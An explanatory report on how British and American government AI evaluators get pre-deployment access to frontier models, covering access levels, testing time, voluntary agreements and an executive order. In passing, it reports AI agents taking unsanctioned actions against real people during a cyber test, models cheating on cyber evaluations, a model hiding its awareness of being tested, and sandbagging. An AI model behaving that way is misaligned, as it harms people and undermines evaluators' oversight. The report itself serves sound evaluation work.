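# How government AI evaluators obtain deep model access, and how they can stay independent and secure

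## State evaluators and the access problem

A state evaluator is a government body that tests AI models, especially frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the leading edge of capability. It tries to find out what a model could do if people misused it or lost control of it, such as whether it could break into computer networks or help someone make a chemical weapon. The UK and the US each run such a body, and the European Union has an office whose duties include testing. Much of the work takes place before a model's release and requires pre-deployment access, which only the developer (the company that trains the model and controls who may use it) can give.

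Older kinds of safety testing seldom have an access problem. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke compares the work with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls and shares the data with the public. That agency can get its cars from a dealer, but nobody sells unreleased AI models. Customer access wouldn't be enough anyway, because the public version of a model refuses many of the requests testers most need to make. Evaluators therefore ask for deep access, which is anything beyond what an ordinary customer gets. It can mean a reduced-safeguard model (a version with refusals and filters weakened or removed), the model's internal signals, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), training records, or time with the people who built it.

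Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their weights. The US centre needed no special access to assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. But when the British and American evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, that summer, they found it behind the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. Governments still have to ask developers for access to the models they most want to examine.

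### Why governments built their own testers

By 2023, developers and a small number of private organisations were already testing AI models. That November, the British government made its case for a public body in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that houses the institute. Ministers described the release of ChatGPT as a "Sputnik moment" and gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. They argued that company testing followed no common standard of quality and mostly took place inside the largest firms, where no outsider could verify the results. A government tester, by contrast, would be free of commercial pressure. They also argued that the state had to understand the technology before it could regulate it sensibly, and that some tests draw on knowledge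 so sensitive that only a government can run them.

The strongest of these arguments for a state evaluator is that it can use secret government knowledge. A competent private auditor with enough access to the model could supply common standards and outside verification. But to judge whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps defeat most people who try, and governments do not give that information to auditors or AI companies. This also means that a state evaluator brings its own secret information to the test.

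The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, and ministers said they would seek the same for its successor. The institute therefore depended on companies for access from the start. The founding paper also said the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

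The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, according to its blog. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. That November and December, they reported joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

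### The bodies as they stand

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside DSIT. DSIT allocated it £66 million for 2025–26, and the institute gives the same figure as its annual funding. In its annual report for that year, DSIT (2026) says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, has over 100 technical staff, and has access agreements with the major developers. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

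Its American counterpart has been renamed twice. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence", or "SI", is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center remains part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

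ABC News puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure, and describes the division as tiny and without a permanent leader. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. This total is not directly comparable with the British one, because NIST counts evaluations and DSIT counts models, but it suggests that the centre's small budget has not prevented it from getting access to the newest systems.

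The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 as part of its own administration, so the office has no separate legal personality. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, makes the Commission responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the office does that work. The office is therefore a regulator with legal powers, whereas the British and American bodies rely on agreement. Testing is one of its jobs, alongside policy and enforcement.

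### One evaluation from notice to report

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2024, describes the institute's routine in detail. Parts of that routine were still aims at the time, and practice has changed since, but the account shows who decides what. Developers make the decisions at the start and at release. The evaluator makes most of those in between, and other parts of government are involved when decisions concern secret material or publication.

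Before a model arrives, the institute writes down its tests, scoring rules, plan for drawing out the model's abilities, and the general form of the headline claims it expects to make. Research directors and outside advisers review all this in advance. The institute calls the practice preregistration and says it does this because a model may arrive close to its release. A useful side effect is that findings are harder to soften later, because the team has already settled their form.

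The developer then notifies the evaluator that a model is coming. Where access is voluntary, the developer chooses when to give notice and which version to offer. The evaluator decides whether the model is worth testing. In its first year, the UK institute focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. It was also considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the final one, to give itself more time. It was unclear how similar a proxy had to be, which depends partly on what the developer discloses about later changes.

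Next comes onboarding, when the developer decides what the evaluator can see and do. This decision shapes the result more than any other. The institute asks for a model with reduced safeguards alongside the version meant for the public, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen tasks). It also asks for regular technical talks with the company's own testers and access to their results. NIST reports that developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards.

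The evaluator chooses which staff may know about the exercise, keeps a list of their names, and assigns separate code names to the company and the test. It may ask the developer to guarantee that it won't log the testers' queries, since a log would reveal the test. Officials from other agencies can also take part at this stage. In the US, they may do so through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the May 2026 agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

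Testing proper runs in tiers:

1. Automated tests cover many subjects quickly. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and they give low confidence that the model has shown the most it can do.
2. If the results suggest a jump in a worrying area, the evaluator spends another one to two weeks on manual work. This includes tailored elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability), new attacks on the safeguards and some probing by experts.
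3. A large jump, or a worrying result from the manual work, leads to several weeks of full expert probing. It may include an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

The evaluator decides when to move up a tier, but the developer sets the release date. Testing a model that triggered all three tiers in turn would take a month or more, so a short testing window can limit how deep the testing goes even if no one refuses a request. The institute also acknowledged that it did not know how often the quick tests would miss an ability that the slow ones would have caught.

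Next the evaluator compares the results with baselines from people and other models, decides what it can claim, and reports to the developer, ideally before release. The developer can then strengthen a safeguard, delay the launch or go ahead unchanged, and the UK institute has no veto. The evaluator also has to choose how much of its method to reveal, because the developer can hardly act on a finding it cannot check, but could prepare a later model for the test if it knew all the details. In 2024 the institute was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touched on national security.

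The last decisions concern who else learns the result. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, findings inform its regular dealings with companies, national security partners and other countries. Publication is decided separately, and either the developer or the government may hold a right to see, delay or edit findings before publication. Governments can also choose not to publish. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, however, the centre released draft guidance for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so it has not stopped publishing entirely. The reports that Congress began asking about in August covered how safely particular systems performed.

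### Two kinds of capture, four kinds of leak

People who call a public body "captured" usually mean industry capture, in which its judgement shifts in favour of the companies it examines, intentionally or not. An evaluator that fears losing access may phrase a finding gently, and staff who came from a company may share its view of which risks are serious. The UK institute planned from the outset to take secondees from industry, and several of its leaders have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The American centre's mandate makes it industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) put support for the spread and adoption of AI across the US economy first among the centre's focus areas. A body with that job has some reason to prefer reassuring results. None of this proves that anyone has distorted a finding, and the UK institute's record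 of finding safety gaps in every leading model is some evidence that it has not.

An evaluator can also fall under political control, where the government of the day shapes its findings, staffing or publications for its own ends. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Some critics fear that the White House will mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

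The UK arrangement has had less attention but is exposed in a similar way. DSIT names two parts of the department as functionally independent, the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council. The institute is not one of them, and DSIT is also responsible for growing the British AI industry.

A "leaky" evaluator is one that lets out what it holds. A leak here means any unauthorised escape, and four things can escape:

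- the model itself, including a reduced-safeguard version;
- the developer's trade secrets, such as how it trained the model or when it plans to launch;
- dangerous findings, for example a working method of defeating the safeguards;
- the state's classified test material, which can reach the developer through something as ordinary as a query log.

The first three would hurt the developer or the public, and the fourth would hurt the state, so each side has reason to distrust the other's security. Besides theft and careless staff, the AI agents being tested can also be a route out. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

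### Why deeper access is a mixed blessing

If an evaluator has only the public version of a model, and the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator learns something about the safeguard but very little about the underlying ability, which a thief or a clever user might still reach. A model with reduced safeguards lets the evaluator measure that ability directly. Fine-tuning and advice from the developer bring the measurement closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. The case for deep access is strong, and the UK institute reached that view through experience.

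Each deeper level of access also gives the evaluator something more valuable to attackers, who would most like to steal a model that will answer anything. The more a test relies on things only the developer can provide, the more the evaluator has to lose by offending the developer, at least where no law compels cooperation.

Measures against one of these dangers can make another worse. Running the test on the developer's computers avoids moving the model but makes it easier for the developer to watch the test. Moving the model to a government system protects the questions but creates a second place from which someone could steal the weights. Limiting access to a few cleared staff makes leaks less likely, but it leaves fewer people who would notice if a superior toned down a finding. Publishing the findings would let outsiders check for such interference, but some of the findings most worth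 checking are too dangerous to publish.

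## What evaluators need to see

How much access an evaluator needs depends on what it is trying to find out. A customer account is enough to learn what a member of the public could get from a model today. Evaluators need more access to find out what the model can do, whether it is performing below its ability in tests, and how far to trust a reassuring score. They also need time, computing power and information from the people who built the model, and a shortage of any of these can make a dangerous model look safe.

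### From ordinary queries to staff interviews

The shallowest kind of access is sending prompts and reading the answers. Ordinary queries show how the product behaves and whether its safeguards stop a plainly worded request, but not whether a model that refused a task could have done it. They are also a poor way to find rare behaviour, because testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts.

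Testers call this black-box access because they see only the model's outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued that auditors needed much more. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises two of the reasons: results depend on which prompts the testers happen to think of, and testers who know nothing of a model's design may misjudge which part of a prompt caused an answer. Casper's group also found black-box methods unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The term now covers more than a customer account. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) applies it to reduced-safeguard models and reasoning traces too, since the tester still sees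 only text that the model produces.

A developer can reduce safeguards by switching off the filters, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers, or by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse. A model with its filters off may still refuse, so a tester measuring ability wants both changes. With such a model, testers can measure how much someone would gain if the safeguards failed. They also need the public version to measure how likely the safeguards are to fail.

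Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working through a problem, before it gives its answer. They help testers tell whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task, refused to, or deliberately performed poorly, which researchers call sandbagging. They also help show whether a success was genuine, which matters because the AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But a trace contains only what the model writes down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model often recognised that it was being tested and did not always put this into words.

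Anthropic could detect the unspoken recognition because it had access to the model's internal signals. Access to some of these signals is called grey-box access. They include activations, the numbers that pass through a model's layers as it works. Testers can train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the activations, to detect things the model doesn't write. But a probe finds only what testers thought to look for, and finding a pattern that usually accompanies deception doesn't prove that the model is being deceptive.

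Another internal signal is the log-probability, which records how likely the model was to choose each word or part of a word. Suppose a model that answers without reasoning first would give a particular dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who only reads outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, while one with log-probabilities can get its probability from a single run. The advantage shrinks for long answers that the model could word in many ways.

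Fine-tuning gives a better estimate than prompting does of the most a determined and fairly skilled person could get out of a model. But a failed attempt may only mean that the evaluator chose poor training examples, and after a successful one, it is still somewhat unclear whether the training revealed an ability or taught a new one.

White-box access goes further, letting the tester read and change every internal signal, fine-tune the model towards any goal, and use gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output. The tester can then check whether any adjustment brings out a behaviour that prompting misses. Charnock and colleagues cite work on open-weight models in which such methods uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting had missed entirely. Most of this doesn't require a copy of the weights, because the developer can keep them on its own servers and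 offer the tools through an interface. An evaluator that holds the weights can work without the developer watching, but can't learn from them alone where a behaviour came from.

Training records show what a model had the chance to learn, and whether a high score might reflect practice on similar tasks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, METR, a private research organisation that tests AI models, reports that the model scored markedly better than earlier Claude models on one AI research task. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for tasks of that kind, and the score alone can't show whether it had. Records can't replace testing, since a model may fail to learn what was in its data or combine harmless material into a dangerous skill.

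Interviews with staff show what the developer already knows, including where the model fails in daily work. In that assessment, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee who follows the model's research abilities. It used its own tests as a supplement. An interviewee can be wrong or have reasons to reassure the evaluator, so the evaluator needs other evidence to check the answers against. METR's tests measured a weakness on tasks requiring judgement, which matched what the employee had described.

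### How a threshold can give opposite verdicts

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has 100 hazardous tasks and has decided in advance to call a model dangerous if it solves 30 or more.

| What the evaluator tests | Tasks solved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, where the model refuses 60 tasks | 12 | Not dangerous |
| The same model with safeguards removed | 35 | Dangerous |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 50 | Dangerous |

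The first verdict is a false negative because the test missed a dangerous ability that the model has. Looking only at the 40 tasks the model attempted would not reliably correct for the refusals, because it assumes that the refused tasks were no easier or harder for the model than the others. The model solved 12 of those 40, or 30%, which would put it exactly on the threshold. If it still solved those 12 once the safeguards were gone, it must also have solved 23 of the 60 it had refused, or 38%, a higher rate than on the tasks it had attempted.

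If the 100 tasks are a random sample of a larger class, the usual 95% margin of error around 12 is about six points, so the evaluator would confidently report a figure between 6 and 18. Running more tasks would narrow that range without moving it towards 35. With safeguards removed, the range is about 26 to 44, which still includes the threshold. Only the fine-tuned model is clearly above it.

All three figures are correct, but each applies to a different kind of user. The 12 applies to a casual user, for as long as the safeguards hold. The 35 applies to someone who gets past them, and the 50 to someone who can retrain the model, such as a thief with the weights or a customer of a fine-tuning service. An evaluator asked about national security will usually care most about the second and third.

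A score will be too high, rather than too low, if the evaluator fine-tunes the model on the same tasks it later uses for scoring. The AI Security Institute avoids this by keeping its elicitation tasks separate from its test tasks.

Anthropic's June 2026 results show a real gap of the same kind. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in attacking 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Mythos 5, with safeguards off, completed 78% of the measured steps. Fable 5 has the same weights, but its safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 40% of the steps. Anthropic concludes that the public product is about as good at cyber tasks as the older model. That may well be true, but an evaluator who could test only the product would have badly underestimated the underlying model.

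### The Access Levels of January 2026

Developers and evaluators have had no common way to describe who gets what access. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, which specify the depth of model access, the information and the time that evaluators receive. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | Access Level 1 (AL1) | Access Level 2 (AL2) | Access Level 3 (AL3) |
|---|---|---|---|
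| Model access | Black-box: outputs, reasoning traces, helpful-only versions, snapshots from training, filters on or off | Grey-box: log-probabilities, filter responses, control over how the model picks words, fine-tuning | White-box: all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to filters |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, design of safeguards, assertions about internal results | Tool settings, detailed methods behind internal tests | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
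| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or cases where release depends on the result |
| Matching standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and names three standards that could count as appropriate, but it doesn't list what each would include. The match in that row is therefore an interpretation.

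They build it from the Code's other provisions and from precedent. For AL1, they point out that signatories must give outside evaluators the least-safeguarded versions of a model, with reasoning traces, for monitoring after release. They argue that doing the same before release would cost about as much and be about as risky. For AL2, they cite companies that have already offered fine-tuning or log-probabilities. AL3 goes beyond precedent, because as far as they could tell no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model. They think frontier companies can provide AL2 now. They also warn that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply with the Code.

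Because the levels are tied to current practice, the standard can rise as developers offer more access, but it could stay low if they all offered little.

The labels are not yet used consistently either. Charnock and colleagues place raw reasoning traces and system prompts at AL1. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, use the same three levels but place both items at AL2. An agreement for "AL1 access" could therefore leave out reasoning traces, which are among the most useful items on the list and among the easiest to provide, so the parties would do better to name each item.

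### Time, computing power and information

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testing windows have often been much shorter. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had 10 business days to test Mythos 5.1 in 2026. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days.

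In a short window, testers can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones, build software to help the model with a particular task, or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. Better access can partly make up for the lack of time. With log-probabilities, for instance, testers can get a precise estimate from fewer runs. More documents help less because they take time to read. Providing more of one resource also doesn't always make up for limiting another. A tester with the full training data but only black-box access, for example, would still find a backdoor very hard to detect.

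Computing power also limits what a test can show. An AI agent works by producing tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the evaluator has to decide how many to allow before stopping it. AISI varied this limit in *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. For its cyber tasks, it estimated the length of task a leading model could complete four times out of five, measured by how long a human would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The agent solved about 8% of the tasks only when it had 10 million tokens or more. With fewer than 30 million, no model finished "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

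A tight token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which tend to be the ones that worry governments most. It also distorts comparisons, since newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the limit, the evaluator should report the score as a lower bound.

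Technical information from the developer makes the other kinds of access more useful. A model might fail a dangerous task because of a line in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and an evaluator who can read the prompt can find out. Internal test results show what the developer has already tested. The most limited form of this information is a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is better than no information but gives an evaluator nothing to check.

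### Is the tested model the released model?

Giving evaluators a model earlier allows longer testing, but the developer may then change the model more before release. The UK institute tested "early checkpoints" of Mythos 5 (versions saved during training), while Anthropic ran most of its own evaluations on the final version. Later training can add abilities or change how readily a model refuses requests. As with the proxy models discussed above, only the developer knows how close these checkpoints are to the released version.

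An evaluator can check in three ways:

1. It can ask for an identifier for the version it tested and a list of all later changes. This is cheap, but it relies on the developer's word.
2. It can keep a fixed set of prompts and run them again on the released model. Answers vary from run to run, so it should compare success rates or log-probabilities instead of individual answers. A large change will show up, but a small or narrowly targeted one may not. The American centre is well placed to do this, because its agreements with developers, as NIST describes them, also cover assessment after release.
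3. It can compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering a single weight produces a different one. If the hash from the test matches the hash of the released model, the weights are identical. Someone still has to confirm that the company's servers really run that file. Compressing the weights to save money would also change the hash, even if the model behaved almost the same.

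Products with identical weights can behave differently. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, yet when Anthropic tested Fable 5 for misuse, over half of the conversations were passed to the older model at some point. Safeguards can also change quickly. Anthropic withdrew both models in June 2026 after the US government restricted them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that the company added before putting Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July. The American centre tested the safeguards with and without the filter. A finding about what a model can do holds as long as the weights stay the same, but a finding about its safeguards applies only to the configuration the evaluator tested.

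### What state evaluators are known to receive

Reduced-safeguard models are the best-documented form of deep access. NIST says that developers frequently provide them. The UK AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that the institute tests models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet.

By January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had also given both bodies several versions of their safeguard filters, details of how the safeguards work, lists of known weaknesses and the scores the filters assign. This is roughly AL2 access. The UK institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less, which falls short even of AL1. State evaluators seem to get their deepest access where their work most directly helps the developer, since a company that learns of a weakness in its filters can fix it before launch.

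Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 would fill some of the gaps for the US government. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company promised earlier access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work with government evaluators, and a "significant" allocation of computing power. It did not specify a number of days or mention weights or training records.

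The public record is too limited to show how typical any of this is. In January 2026 a member of the UK Parliament asked whether the institute had received pre-release access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders rely mostly on developers' system cards and the evaluators' own reports, and neither consistently states how deep the access was or how many days evaluators were given.

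Access to one model also doesn't guarantee access to the next. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that three months later Anthropic declined to submit the successor to the institute but gave similar American organisations access. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

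## Voluntary agreements and their terms

Government evaluators in Britain and the US get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, often memoranda of understanding. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, usually without giving either one a right to sue if the other stops. Nothing in Anthropic's published agreement with the British government, for example, obliged the company to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1. The British government has published its memoranda with three developers in full. NIST did not release the texts of the American agreements when it announced them, so outsiders know mainly the terms that NIST or the companies have chosen to mention.

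### What an agreement has to settle

The parties first have to decide which models the agreement covers. They can name specific models, set a threshold of size or capability, or use a looser phrase such as "major new models", which is how NIST describes what its 2024 agreements cover. A loose phrase doesn't go out of date, but the parties could disagree about whether a release like Mythos 5.1 is a new model or an update.

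The timing of access is hard to specify. A developer could keep a promise of access "before release" by sending the model to the evaluator the afternoon before. If the parties agree on a number of days instead, they have to choose which release to count back from, because selected customers may get a model well before the public does. They also have to decide which version the evaluator receives.

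A clause on depth of access lists what the developer will provide along with the model, such as versions with reduced safeguards, internal signals, documents and staff time. A permitted-use clause limits what officials may do with this access. An intelligence service would have uses beyond testing for a model that will attack computer networks on request, so a developer has good reason to want officials limited to evaluation.

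Agreements have to protect both sides' intellectual property. The developer wants to keep its designs secret, and the evaluator wants to keep its test questions out of the developer's training data. The evaluator's findings can't be restricted in the same way, because the developer needs them to fix flaws, and in practice developers have used them freely. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), British testers found a set of universal jailbreaks (attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request), and OpenAI used the set to measure and improve its monitoring.

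A nondisclosure clause binds the people who have seen this material, and it can even cover the fact that a test took place. The exceptions matter most, because without them an official who found a serious flaw might be unable to tell a legislative committee, or another company whose model had the same flaw.

Rules on sharing with other agencies involve a similar choice. A finding about chemical weapons is of little use until it reaches people who work on chemical weapons, but each new recipient could leak it. The choice is harder when the recipient is a foreign partner. In 2024 NIST planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback in collaboration with the British institute. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology, the two governments also agreed to exchange staff between their institutes. Neither the plan nor the agreement settles whether the institutes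 may share a developer's model, or an unpublished finding about it, with each other.

The weakest form of publication review lets the developer read a draft and point out errors or dangerous details. A stronger form lets it delay publication, perhaps until it has fixed a flaw, and the strongest lets it block publication. An agreement can give the government the same rights over its own evaluator. Only the text of the clause would show which form applies, and neither the British memoranda nor NIST's announcements include such a clause.

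An exit clause sets how long the agreement lasts, how much notice a party must give before leaving, and what happens to models and documents the evaluator still holds. Without a notice period, a developer can leave unannounced by not sending the next model.

### The American agreements from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each one as a memorandum that established a framework for receiving models before and after release. The parties would also work together on how to evaluate and reduce risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the deal and said it was important for this to happen "at the national level", according to SC Magazine.

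By May 2026 NIST had renegotiated both agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the renegotiated terms reflected directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, but did not say which clauses had changed. In describing the agreements' purpose, it emphasised safety research in 2024 but national security and a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" in 2026.

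Two of the practices NIST disclosed, testing in classified environments and using evaluators from across government, are linked because specialists can bring secret questions to a test only if the computers are approved for secret material. The developer may then never learn what they asked. NIST did not break down its total of more than 40 evaluations by company, date or depth, so it is impossible to tell from the total whether the new terms gave evaluators better access than the old ones.

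| Clause | In NIST's announcements | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Major new models" (2024) | What counts as major |
| Timing | Before and after public release | Number of days |
| Depth | Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards | Whether any agreement requires this |
| Permitted use | Evaluation, research and information-sharing | Whether any uses are forbidden |
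| Intellectual property | No terms | Who owns test methods and results |
| Nondisclosure | No terms | What staff may reveal, and to whom |
| Sharing | Evaluators from across government may take part | Which agencies, and whether allies may see results |
| Publication review | No terms | Whether developers can delay or edit findings |
| Exit | No terms | Length, notice and return of materials |

The legal form of the newer agreements is also unclear. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding but refers to the 2026 ones only as agreements. According to NIST's *Announcement*, the centre signed a formal research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit software developer, for a project on secure evaluations. It may or may not have used the same form with the AI companies.

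### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump created a second route to pre-deployment access, separate from NIST's agreements. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also known as Executive Order 14409, deals with it in section 3. The route works as follows:

1. Within 60 days, officials from several departments develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
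2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting senior cyber and science officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
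5. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access.

Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the decision in the second step. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order doesn't list either of them among the officials the NSA director must consult about a particular model. The route is also narrower than the work of NIST's centre because it depends on cyber ability alone. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, whereas OpenAI's agreement with the centre has led to tests of chemical and biological capabilities as well.

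Because the benchmark is classified, Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expects that developers of models with strong cyber abilities will have to ask the government whether the order covers them. A company may therefore have to reveal that an unfinished model exists before it knows whether the order applies.

The order counts its 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. If a company planned to give a model to those partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access would begin no earlier than 1 September, and the review period would end on 1 October, a month before the public release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered five would be within the order's terms. Thirty calendar days contain about 20 to 22 working days, so the American maximum is close to the minimum in Europe's Code.

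The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These cover most of what a developer would worry about, including theft by the government's own staff, but the order doesn't specify what the protections must involve. It also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government, so a developer whose model leaked from a federal computer would have to rely on a contract or another law.

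Officials were to write the details into a voluntary framework with developers. The White House completed the framework in August 2026 but has not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it leaves out open models and that officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so agencies can't cite it as a source of power to block a release. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and elsewhere the order preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws.

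An earlier draft of the executive order allowed evaluators 90 days. Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May but abruptly rejected it. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* describes the draft as a voluntary scheme almost identical to the final order except for the number of days. The technology news site TNW describes the draft review as mandatory, with formal powers for the government to evaluate models. The change spared companies two months of waiting by LaCasse's account, and compulsory testing by TNW's. On both accounts evaluators lost time, since 90 days would have been enough to complete all three tiers of the UK institute's testing routine and fix what the testers found.

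Developers welcomed the shorter version. Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out commitments on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

### The British memoranda

The UK government's three published memoranda with AI companies are broad partnership documents, mostly about public services, science and economic growth, with a paragraph or less on testing. They are *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (all 2025).

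| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Operative words on the institute | "will continue their research collaboration" | "may include" a "technical information sharing programme" | "priority technical access to its frontier models" |
| Promise of model access | None | None | Yes, with no dates or depth |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
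| Legal force | "not legally binding" | "not legally binding" | "not legally binding" |

Only Google DeepMind promised access to models, and its promise is vague. "Priority" could mean ahead of the public or merely ahead of other researchers, and the clause doesn't mention release dates. "Technical access" could mean anything from an ordinary interface to the weights. The promise is still firmer than what other governments have accepted. In its April 2026 memorandum with Anthropic, the Australian Government (2026) obtained "technical exchanges" with its AI Safety Institute, but the memorandum doesn't mention access to unreleased models.

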